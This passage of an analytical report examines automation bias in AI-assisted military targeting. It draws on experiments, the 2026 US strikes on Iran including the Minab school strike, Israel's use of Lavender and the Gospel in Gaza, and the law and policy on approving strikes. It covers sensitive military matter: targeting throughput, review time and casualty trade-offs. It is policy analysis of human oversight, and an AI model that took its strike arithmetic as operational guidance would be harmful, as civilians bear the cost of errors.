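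Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

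These doctors had years of training and the scan in front of them, yet they went wrong far more often than the cadets. The run of ten correct suggestions may be part of the reason. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A targeting tool that is right nineteen times out of twenty could have the same effect, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors as they become rarer.

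### Judging before seeing the advice

The radiologists' experiment suggests a remedy called a cognitive forcing function, which psychologists have tested in several fields. It makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, usually by hiding the answer until they have recorded their own judgement. Talbert would hide a model's confidence score in the same way.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judge whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. People who saw its wrong assessment before they judged were less accurate than people who judged before seeing it. The task was modelled on RisCanvi, software that Catalan prisons use to predict which inmates will reoffend. Prison officials see the software's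 assessment first and disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion did better than those who saw it first. Every group still showed some automation bias.

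Such measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy hard thinking, which fits the finding in *To Trust or to Think* that people who do enjoy it benefit most. A force might therefore gain more by choosing reviewers who enjoy hard thinking than by redesigning their screens. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This favours files that show reviewers the few pictures that would prove the nomination wrong.

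Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's advice also takes time and annoys them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that cut overreliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure were significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they saw it after making their own judgement. If judging first added two minutes to each of 1,000 reviews a day, it would add about 33 hours of work a day.

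Whether those hours are worth spending depends on the same calculation as before. Suppose that judging first raises the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch from 60 to 75 percent, while they still reject 10 percent of right ones. Of the 1,000 nominations, they then pass 720 right targets and 50 wrong ones, so 94 percent of the list is right. With 500 weapons, that means about 468 good strikes instead of 450. Those 18 extra good strikes are well worth 33 hours of staff work if the weapons are expensive missiles. With only 300 nominations, the extra work produces no more good strikes, though it prevents nine more wrong ones.

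A reviewer can also lose the independent judgement the method depends on. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An officer who has spent a year agreeing with one model may repeat its mistakes even when recording a first judgement without seeing its advice. Regular practice without the software, on targets whose identity is known, would help reviewers keep their skill and show commanders who has lost it.

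## What the air campaigns in Iran and Gaza show

Recent air campaigns give rougher evidence than laboratory experiments, because experimenters know the right answer for every picture they show, while officers may learn that a target was wrong only months later, or never. Unlike the experiments, though, the campaigns provide evidence about what limits the number of strikes once AI helps supply the targets, and about how an error harms the side that makes it.

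### What set the pace over Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and then slowed down. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 325 a day after the first day. The pace then held steady by the administration's counts, at about 323 targets a day up to the 32nd day and 333 a day over the next six, though all these counts are round numbers.

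Any planned air war is likely to have a busy first day and then settle into a slower routine. Before the war, a force builds up a stock of targets, loaded missiles and rested crews, and it can use much of that stock at once. After that, it depends on what it can replace each day. Destroyers generally have to return to port to reload their launch tubes, and aircraft need fuel, repairs and rested crews.

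Approval probably did not limit the later pace of strikes, since three reviewers at a time could have kept up with it. A shortage of targets is also unconvincing if Maven could process 5,000 a day, as GZERO Media reported, because the strikes amounted to about one in fifteen of those. A limited supply of weapons and aircraft remains a possible explanation, and it would fit the steady daily number of strikes well. The Pentagon may also have wanted no more strikes than that.

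All of this is inference, because public accounts don't say how many targets staff had ready before the war or how long approvers spent on each. If only a handful of senior officers could approve strikes, approvals might have been slow despite the arithmetic. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report relaying The Atlantic, says the Pentagon put the cost of operations and munitions at $48 billion and asked for another $67 billion. Those totals don't separate missiles from fuel, so they can't show whether any weapon ran short.

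If the supply of weapons, not targets, set the pace, faster approval would have added no strikes. But that limit can change during a campaign. While enemy air defences still work, an attacker relies on long-range missiles, which are expensive and slow to replace. Once the defences are down, aircraft can fly closer and drop cheaper bombs, and the number of flights becomes the limit. The White House count includes 1,500 air defence targets, so American forces may have passed through both stages.

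The count also includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones, together over a quarter of the total. Factories and most headquarters don't move, so careful review of these targets need not have prevented any strikes.

### How much of the first day belongs to AI

CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase but does not state the baseline. Taken literally, the figure would mean that American forces could once strike only about 100 targets in a day, but by Mosley's comparison the force that opened the 2003 Iraq war struck more than 500 in a day without such software. The figure may instead refer to how many targets a staff can develop in a day, which would be a more plausible effect of AI.

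The best evidence of what Maven did comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included judging how well each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of this work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review.

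That saving mattered because in the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left the staff less time to settle the targets. Software that turns hours into minutes could well have made the target list longer. But the software did not find every target, since analysts had entered at least one in a military database years before.

Admiral Cooper said in a March briefing that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The planners of the first day's strikes likewise hoped to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran retaliated. According to an Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, the first hours of retaliation were the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Defences stopped most of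 the attack, but a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. In November, WHDH's *Hegseth calls Iran war necessary and waves off ‘the noise’* reported that Iran could still strike ships in the Strait of Hormuz and bases that American forces use.

Striking 13,000 targets did not stop Iran from retaliating, so the number of targets struck is a poor measure of what the campaign achieved. People who value speed can fairly answer that the retaliation would have been worse without the first day's strikes, but outsiders cannot test that.

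### The school at Minab

The first day's list included a primary school. On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. The Los Angeles Times calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century by number of children killed.

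Nearly all the casualty figures for the Minab school strike come from Iranian sources. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) relays an Iranian count of 168 dead, including 123 children aged seven to twelve. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist whom Fox News quoted in March, said that only the regime's sources had confirmed any number. Later accounts mostly agree on about 120 children but disagree about the total, and the US government has confirmed none of these figures.

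Even the sequence of the attack is uncertain. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who looked at satellite images and video for Reuters, thought several weapons had hit the school and the neighbouring compound at nearly the same time. The timing matters for human checks because 40 minutes might have been long enough for someone to see what the first missile had hit.

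The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, but the evidence points to American forces. Israel was attacking launch sites in western Iran while American forces attacked the south. Within days, US military investigators thought that American forces were probably responsible, and officials involved in the inquiry later said that some Pentagon staff had known within hours. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime.

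### A compound that had become a school

Years earlier, American intelligence had correctly recorded the site as a military compound. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, where the old label stayed.

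This resembles the CIA's wrong map of Belgrade in 1999, but at Minab the American government already had the correct information, and it was visible in recent satellite pictures that anyone could buy. The target folder would have listed the site as an IRGC facility, but someone who looked at a new picture for five minutes would probably have caught the error.

According to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, senior officers ignored warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. Officials told CNN that the officers did so for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, did not review the site. Such a review was routine but optional, and officials are unsure whether it would have raised doubts.

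According to the UN mission, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The two explanations can both be true, since a report about a commander is easier to believe if the database already lists the place as a base. But they affect the argument differently, because a building can wait for a second look, whereas a commander may leave. If the planners were after a person, taking time for review risked missing the commander. The Pentagon's investigators, at least in what officials have disclosed, describe the school as a place on a list.

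### What part AI played

The school went into Maven under the wrong label, along with the other candidates, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected that. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

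Earlier reports gave AI a smaller part. In March, as Klare notes, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". That is compatible with the later account, since the old label was a human error and no computer-vision model mistook a playground for a barracks. The software affected the staff, who seem to have assumed that it had already done a check that nobody was doing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned of this habit. It is a broader failing than automation bias as the experiments measure it, because the staff were treating the lack of a warning as reassurance more than they were following a particular piece of bad advice.

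Officials have not disclosed several facts that would settle the matter: how highly the software ranked the site and why, whether the person who approved the strike saw a recent picture, and how long that person spent on the decision. As far as anyone has reported, people made the final decision, as Cooper promised they would. That makes the case awkward for anyone who thinks human approval is sufficient protection. Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

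Palantir has since changed the software. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it, and that it has already caught some anomalies. If this single anonymous source is right, software can do some of the checking that was missing at Minab without taking any of the approver's time. The tool would also need access to the contrary evidence, which at Minab was in a separate system.

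### An investigation without a report

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. He submitted findings in April, CNN reported, but officials wanted to look further into causes that went back years. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always does a deeper study after a notable strike, but it had not begun one by early July because nobody had ordered it.

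By September, officials were saying that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the elections. In late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not explained the strike. Iran said that month it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

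### What the missed check cost

The direct military loss was small. The strike wasted two missiles on a building in which the UN mission found no sign of military use. American forces went on striking more than 300 targets a day, so the campaign did not visibly slow.

The political loss was much larger but is harder to separate from the general unpopularity of the war. In March, the UN Human Rights Council opened an urgent debate on the strike (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Defence bills in both chambers would force its release. A resolution to impeach him cited cuts made to a civilian-harm office before the strike (The Korea Times, *House Republicans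 quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth*, 2026). It failed on 10 November by 211 votes to 204.

The school was one of many items in that resolution, whose eight counts also covered Yemen and Venezuela. Republicans also lost both houses of Congress in the midterms, and some blamed the war and the price of petrol. It would be a stretch to attribute any particular number of votes to the strike on the school. But the strike gave opponents of the war a specific and terrible event to point to, and it gave Congress a reason to ask for control over how the military investigates itself.

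Secrecy may have harmed the military campaign too. CNN's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used them. Other errors came to light. A letter from members of Congress, published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), lists a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd, also on the first day, that killed 21 people. Central Command denies attacking the town that day. The letter also cites a wedding in Kuhestak in September, where five civilians died when an American bomb aimed at a communications complex reportedly missed. Although verifying the target would not have prevented those deaths, checking who was nearby might have.

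However, the check would take staff time and delay some sound strikes. Staff time is the smaller problem, since fourteen people could have looked at a recent picture of every first-day target in one day. The delays are more serious. Suppose that two of the 1,000 targets were wrong, which is about what the public record shows for the first day, and that reviewers wrongly held back 10 percent of the rest. They would delay about 100 sound strikes to stop at most two bad ones.

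That is a bad trade for a force that needs to blind an enemy on the first morning, and the intensity of Iran's retaliation suggests the urgency was real. Three things weaken the objection. The force can still strike a held-back building the next day, with hardly any loss except surprise. A check that asks only whether a site has changed since someone last looked would hold back far fewer than 10 percent. And the two errors are only those that outsiders have found, since the Pentagon has published no error rate. Reviewers could also have looked most closely at the oldest entries, which would have put the school near the top of the list.

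### Gaza and the supply of targets

Israel ran short of targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, which did not happen in the air campaign in Iran. Israeli intelligence used Lavender to mark people and a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine it switched on during the 2021 fighting produced 100 a day.

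The number of strikes rose too. The army reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. That is about 430 a day, roughly four times the 2014 rate. Some of the increase must reflect Israel's wish to hit harder after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but the Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army's prepared list of targets ran down early in the war and that the Gospel refilled it. The evidence that AI raised the number of strikes is stronger for Gaza than for Iran.

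The supply of weapons was a different kind of limit. Sources in a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior suspects because it did not want to use scarce precision bombs on them. Scarcity gives an army a military reason to review its targets. An army with plenty of cheap bombs loses that reason, because striking the wrong house does it little military harm, even though the strike may kill or injure the people who live there.

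The same sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that a sample check had found it wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the person was a man, which would catch few errors other than women marked by mistake.

The army disputes this. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not as a list of people it may attack. The Washington Post's later report does not confirm the 20-second figure, but people familiar with the practice told the paper that the army used to require two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. They said that some poorly trained soldiers skipped even that. The army replied that such tools had made its process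 more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The 20-second figure remains unproven, because the sources are anonymous and the army has an interest in disputing it, but two separate investigations reported that the army weakened its checks.

The pace probably did not rule out careful review. Whether a man is a fighter and where he is tonight are separate questions, and only the second must be answered quickly. If checking the evidence against each person took an analyst a full hour, 200 analysts working twelve-hour days would get through 37,000 names in about fifteen days, and the war lasted far longer than that. In the meantime, the army could have struck the people it had already confirmed as fighters. It would have been slower in the first two weeks, when it wanted speed most.

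### Did more targets bring more success?

The war in Gaza suggests that having many targets is not enough to win quickly. Israel killed thousands of fighters and many commanders. Yet in January 2025, fifteen months into the war, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. Israeli soldiers killed Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader, in October 2024 after a patrol came across him by chance.

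Blinken's estimate is a reason not to treat the target list as a measure of progress, especially when the system adds low-ranking people whom the group can replace. RUSI's judgement that Israel seemed to use AI more for speed than for accuracy is consistent with this. The estimate doesn't prove that the additional strikes were useless, since Hamas might have been stronger without them and recruits had reasons to join besides the bombing.

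In May 2024 the United States held back a shipment of heavy bombs to Israel because it feared they would kill civilians in the crowded city of Rafah. Nobody has traced that decision to Lavender. Still, an army that depends on a foreign supplier can lose munitions by striking carelessly, so looser checks may reduce the number of strikes it can carry out later.

### Wars in which the attacker could come back tomorrow

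Israel faced almost no air defence in Gaza, and the United States struck much of Iran's air defences. In both wars the attacker could usually return to a fixed target a day later, so a delay in approval did little military harm. These campaigns are therefore good evidence about planned strikes on buildings and lists of people compiled in advance, but much weaker evidence about a war in which an aircraft may get only one chance to reach its target and the enemy jams the link to the reviewers.

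Iran had mobile launchers, and the attack on the base in Kuwait shows that a weaker opponent can take advantage of delay. But the published figures combine launchers with factories, and neither government has disclosed how many target nominations reviewers rejected or how many launchers drove away while an approver was still deciding. With those two numbers, an analyst could work out how much military value each campaign lost to careful review.

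## What law and policy require of approval in any war

A commander who learned that many launchers were escaping because of review could still remove only part of it. The law of armed conflict, which binds armies in every war, sets some of what an approver must do. Governments and commanders have added the rest as policy, which they can withdraw by order. Officers can easily confuse the two because they learn both from the same orders and training.

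### What the law requires

Most of the relevant law is in Articles 48 to 57 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction limits attacks to the enemy's fighters and to military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A barracks that has been turned into a school no longer meets that test.

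Under the rule of proportionality, commanders must not attack a lawful target if they expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty contains no formula for this comparison, so someone has to judge each case.

Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

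None of these articles sets a minimum review time, a number of reviewers or a rank for the approver. Another article requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it does not require a lawyer's opinion on every strike. Legally, each approval safeguard is therefore one possible way to verify a target. A force may replace a ten-minute review with another check that does the same job, but it may not drop a feasible and useful check without replacing it.

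### States outside the treaty

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, still applies to both. Charles Pede, a retired general who was the US Army's senior lawyer, writes in *Mind the Gap* (Articles of War, 2024) that the protocol expresses the customary rule on proportionality most clearly. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the core rules customary in civil wars too. They therefore cover counterinsurgency, although the protocol's drafters were mostly thinking of wars between states.

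States disagree more about what an approver should do when in doubt. Under Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that the law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) quotes an earlier warning that accepting the treaty's wording may lead legal advisers to demand higher and higher standards. The Pentagon changed its own reading of the law, not a treaty, so it could reverse the change.

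The law can also differ between allies. Mark Lattimer, who runs a civilian-rights organisation, notes in Articles of War's *Challenging Common Assumptions About Civilian Protection in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2026) that the United States, unlike many of its allies, counts "war-sustaining" objects, including those that earn money for the enemy, as military objectives. An opium warehouse that funds an insurgency could pass legal review in an American headquarters and fail in an allied one.

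### The same building with ten minutes and with two days

A weapons treaty that the United States has ratified defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The effort required therefore varies with the situation. Suppose that software nominates a building on the edge of a town as an enemy brigade's command post, and the target folder holds a database entry that is several years old and a call intercepted yesterday. Less checking is practicable if the staff expects the brigade's officers to leave in ten minutes than if they are staying and the approver has two days.

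| What the attacker must do | With ten minutes | With two days |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the building is a command post | Open the newest picture, note the age of the entry, search the no-strike list, watch any live video | Also order new pictures, look for children or families, seek a second kind of intelligence, find whoever made the entry |
| Keep civilian harm to a minimum | Pick the least destructive suitable weapon within reach | Also choose an hour when the street is empty, and consider a warning |
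| Judge whether the expected harm is excessive | Estimate from the houses visible nearby | Estimate from two days of watching who comes and goes |
| Call off the strike if the building proves to be civilian | Until nobody can stop or divert the weapon | The same |

A short deadline reduces how much checking the law demands, but it does not make an unverified building a lawful target. An approver who sees a playground in the newest picture must refuse the strike, whether four minutes or forty hours remain. The approver must also refuse if time runs out without good reason to believe that the building is a command post, even if the officers then escape.

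The kind of war affects what is practicable. Over Afghanistan, a drone could circle a compound for days. Against a state that shoots down drones, two days of watching may be impossible even if the target stays put, and the approver has to rely on satellite pictures and intercepted signals instead. Pede describes a harder case, in which a peer enemy attacks American troops from buildings on the edge of a town. The troops will fire back without knowing whether families are still inside, because hesitation may mean defeat, and in his view the law allows it. They still have to assess proportionality, though they may do so briefly. A peer war will probably produce many more such moments than a counterinsurgency, but it will also involve depots and headquarters far behind the front, where a new picture is as easy to check as in any other war.

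It also matters who set the deadline. The enemy decides when its officers leave, but the attacker is largely responsible for a long queue. Seven reviewers working round the clock for two days have 336 hours between them, which allows about 20 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations or more than three hours for each of 100. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure they created, and this applies most clearly to the longer queue. The line is still hard to draw, because military considerations count towards which precautions are feasible, and a commander may have a sound reason to hit a thousand targets at once.

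Faster software can raise or lower the standard for what checks are feasible. If it brings up the latest picture of a building in seconds, an approver can hardly claim there was no time to look. But Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that once armies are used to approving strikes at high speed, people may start to judge what is feasible, and even what counts as a reasonable mistake, by that speed.

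A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who appeared in a Sky documentary alleges that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, that the agency fell far behind in Iran, and that its leaders accepted this. If he is right, staff had years to correct entries like the one for the school at Minab. The revalidation rule is policy, not law, but a force that breaks its own rule will struggle to argue that following it was not feasible.

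### Whether approvers can still judge

Meeting the duty to verify targets depends on the approver's ability to check them. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI can weaken that ability even when a person approves every strike. Armies describe decision-support systems as aids to human judgement, and most of the legal debate has been about autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo use reports on Israeli operations since October 2023 to argue that decision-support systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain people's role in decisions with legal consequences. The pace leaves less time for each case, the software makes errors, and automation bias makes people less likely to notice them. An approver may then be formally in charge but unable to take the precautions that Article 57 requires.

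Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, similarly fears that officers will reduce proportionality to arithmetic. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths that commanders have used to decide who may approve a strike. Staff may come to treat it as the number of civilians they are allowed to kill. But three expected deaths could be excessive in a strike on an empty truck and acceptable in a strike on a launcher about to fire on a city.

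These arguments explain how AI could lead to unlawful strikes, but they don't establish how often it does. Dorsey and Bo rely on accounts from Gaza that the Israeli military disputes. The law doesn't require long thought for its own sake, so an approver can lawfully verify a tank in an open field in seconds. Dorsey and Bo's case is strongest for people whom software has selected as targets based on their phone records.

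Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend "meaningful human control", a term campaigners coined in the debate over autonomous weapons, to software that only advises. By their standard, people have such control if they can check what the software claims to have detected, form an informed judgement of its advice, foresee the likely effects of following it, and filter out what they distrust. Someone who approves each strike without being able to do these things has only the appearance of control.

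They also distinguish an inherent lack of time from an induced one. A nuclear missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch, and the country under attack cannot extend that. In Gaza, according to the reports they cite, superiors created the shortage by judging officers on how many targets they produced. In the nuclear case, they also doubt that faster detection gives people more time to think, because someone must then check the alarm, which may use up the minutes saved. This objection is weaker for a strike on a building, because a false nuclear alarm could cause a catastrophe and so needs far more checking than a recent picture of a yard.

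They propose software that slows people down before high-stakes decisions and warns them when they may be relying on it too much, a clear division of responsibility from design to use, and training that makes officers both familiar with the software and sceptical of it. They would like a treaty to require all this or, failing that, national manuals. They also argue that states can read existing law as requiring this kind of control. That goes beyond the text of Article 57, which requires verification and does not mention software. Unless states accept that reading, extended human control is mainly a policy proposal, though one built on an existing duty.

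Officials reply that the law already deals with the problem by making a commander responsible. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Lyngaas writes that, apart from that responsibility, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain armies may use AI. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends Israel's practice on similar grounds, arguing that the army uses AI only to gather intelligence and that legal advisers review targets later.

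The officials are right that no rule forbids software from proposing a target. But Dorsey and Bo doubt that the person who decides can verify what the software proposes, and naming a responsible commander does not resolve that doubt. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To meet that test, commanders need a file that names the sources behind a target nomination, and time to read it.

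### When officers mistake policy for law

If the law leaves so much open, many of the checks that slow approval must come from policy. Pede and Colonel Peter Hayden argued in 2021 that officers had stopped distinguishing between the two. Their article in *Military Review*, "The Eighteenth Gap", added a legal weakness to the Army's list of gaps in its readiness for conventional war. According to Articles of War's *Multi-Domain Operations*, commanders and lawyers brought counterinsurgency policies into exercises for large wars, where the restrictions were too strict. Lattimer quotes one belief that Pede and Hayden considered dangerous, that "precision warfighting is legally required under the rules of war". Attackers must take care in choosing weapons, but no rule requires them to use guided ones for every strike.

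Pede's best illustration is a 2020 conversation with six senior infantry commanders after a large exercise. An enemy in a fortified city had shelled their troops, and they had not fired back. They told him they believed they had the authority to return fire but had checked with headquarters anyway. They had added an approval safeguard that neither the law nor, as they understood them, their orders required.

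That is one anecdote about six officers, retold by an advocate. The complaint is still current, since Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) warns that today's senior leaders will fall back on rules that spelled out when a commander had to be involved. Showing that the habit is common and harmful would require counting how often units in exercises sought approval they didn't need and measuring what they lost by waiting.

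In remarks covered in *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT hangover, ROE, war-sustaining targets* (2020), Pede said that compliance with the law would stay strict but that restrictions that come only from policy would need adjusting. He also calls the rules of the counterinsurgency years "absolutely necessary" for the wars in which armies adopted them. A check can therefore be worth keeping for military or political reasons even if no law requires it, and his distinction between law and policy does not by itself show which checks to drop.

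Habits can also spread in the other direction. Modirzadeh (2025), in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, studies American military lawyers who are working out how the law would apply in a war against a peer such as China. In a passage that Lattimer quotes, she warns that their arguments already shape how lawyers teach and apply the law, even though no such war has begun. Lattimer fears that forces will then fight insurgents with a much greater tolerance for civilian deaths. If officers carried habits from Afghanistan into exercises for a large war, the same mechanism could produce the effect he fears. An order that marked each check as required by law or by policy, and named the operations to which the policy applied, would reduce both risks and take little effort.

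### The civilian-harm action plan

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians are. Most of this work comes before approval and need not lengthen it. In December 2023 a Pentagon instruction made the approach standing policy. Pede welcomed the instruction but cautioned that it created no new law and might add to commanders' hesitation. He expected that none of its procedures would apply in some intense fighting.

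The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed what was left in May 2026. According to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون* (2026), an Arabic article that relays The Intercept's reporting, the department should have carried out the plan by the end of 2025 but had not fully met any of its 11 main objectives, and 133 actions remained unfinished. It had stopped funding a platform for recording civilian harm, ended the steering committee's meetings, and reassigned or lost many of the specialists. The inspector general warned that the cuts endangered civilians and made American operations less effective.

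Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until he was removed, called the review a whitewash because it ignored what he says was a deliberate attempt to shut the programme immediately. Bryant is not neutral, but the staffing figures support much of his complaint. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which also relays reporting from The Intercept, reports that during 2025 the centre shrank from 40 people to nine and the equivalent staff at Central Command from ten to one. If that one person had spent ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, the work would have taken about fourteen twelve-hour days.

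Software now does some civilian protection work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up this work, and Truthout reports that troops use Maven to assess the civilian environment. Such tools could give approvers better files without delaying them, provided the assessments are accurate.

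Hegseth cannot lawfully withdraw all of this policy on his own, because Congress has written parts of it into statute. The inspector general warned that the department might be breaking its own policies, which rest on federal law. Members of Congress think the administration may be violating the law, according to Rose (2026) in *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*. Congress also requires a public count of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 for 2025, not counting deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

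Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that criticism since then may lead to a partial restoration of the program. The officers' advice means that some senior commanders wanted to keep the policy that Pede feared would make them hesitate.

### Looser rules of engagement

Hegseth has promised to end what he calls "stupid rules of engagement". The rules are mostly secret, so outsiders know more about the direction of the changes than about their exact terms. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that by March 2026 the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and had broadened the categories of targets.

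The law does not specify the approver's rank, so lowering the level of authority is purely a matter of policy. It can shorten the wait without weakening the check, because a colonel with enough time and staff can verify a building as carefully as a general. Broader target categories raise a legal question as well, since every building in a new category must still be a military objective. They also add nominations. Even under the same review rule, if nominations double and the number of reviewers does not change, a ten-minute review becomes a five-minute one.

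## Whether war against a peer calls for lighter checks

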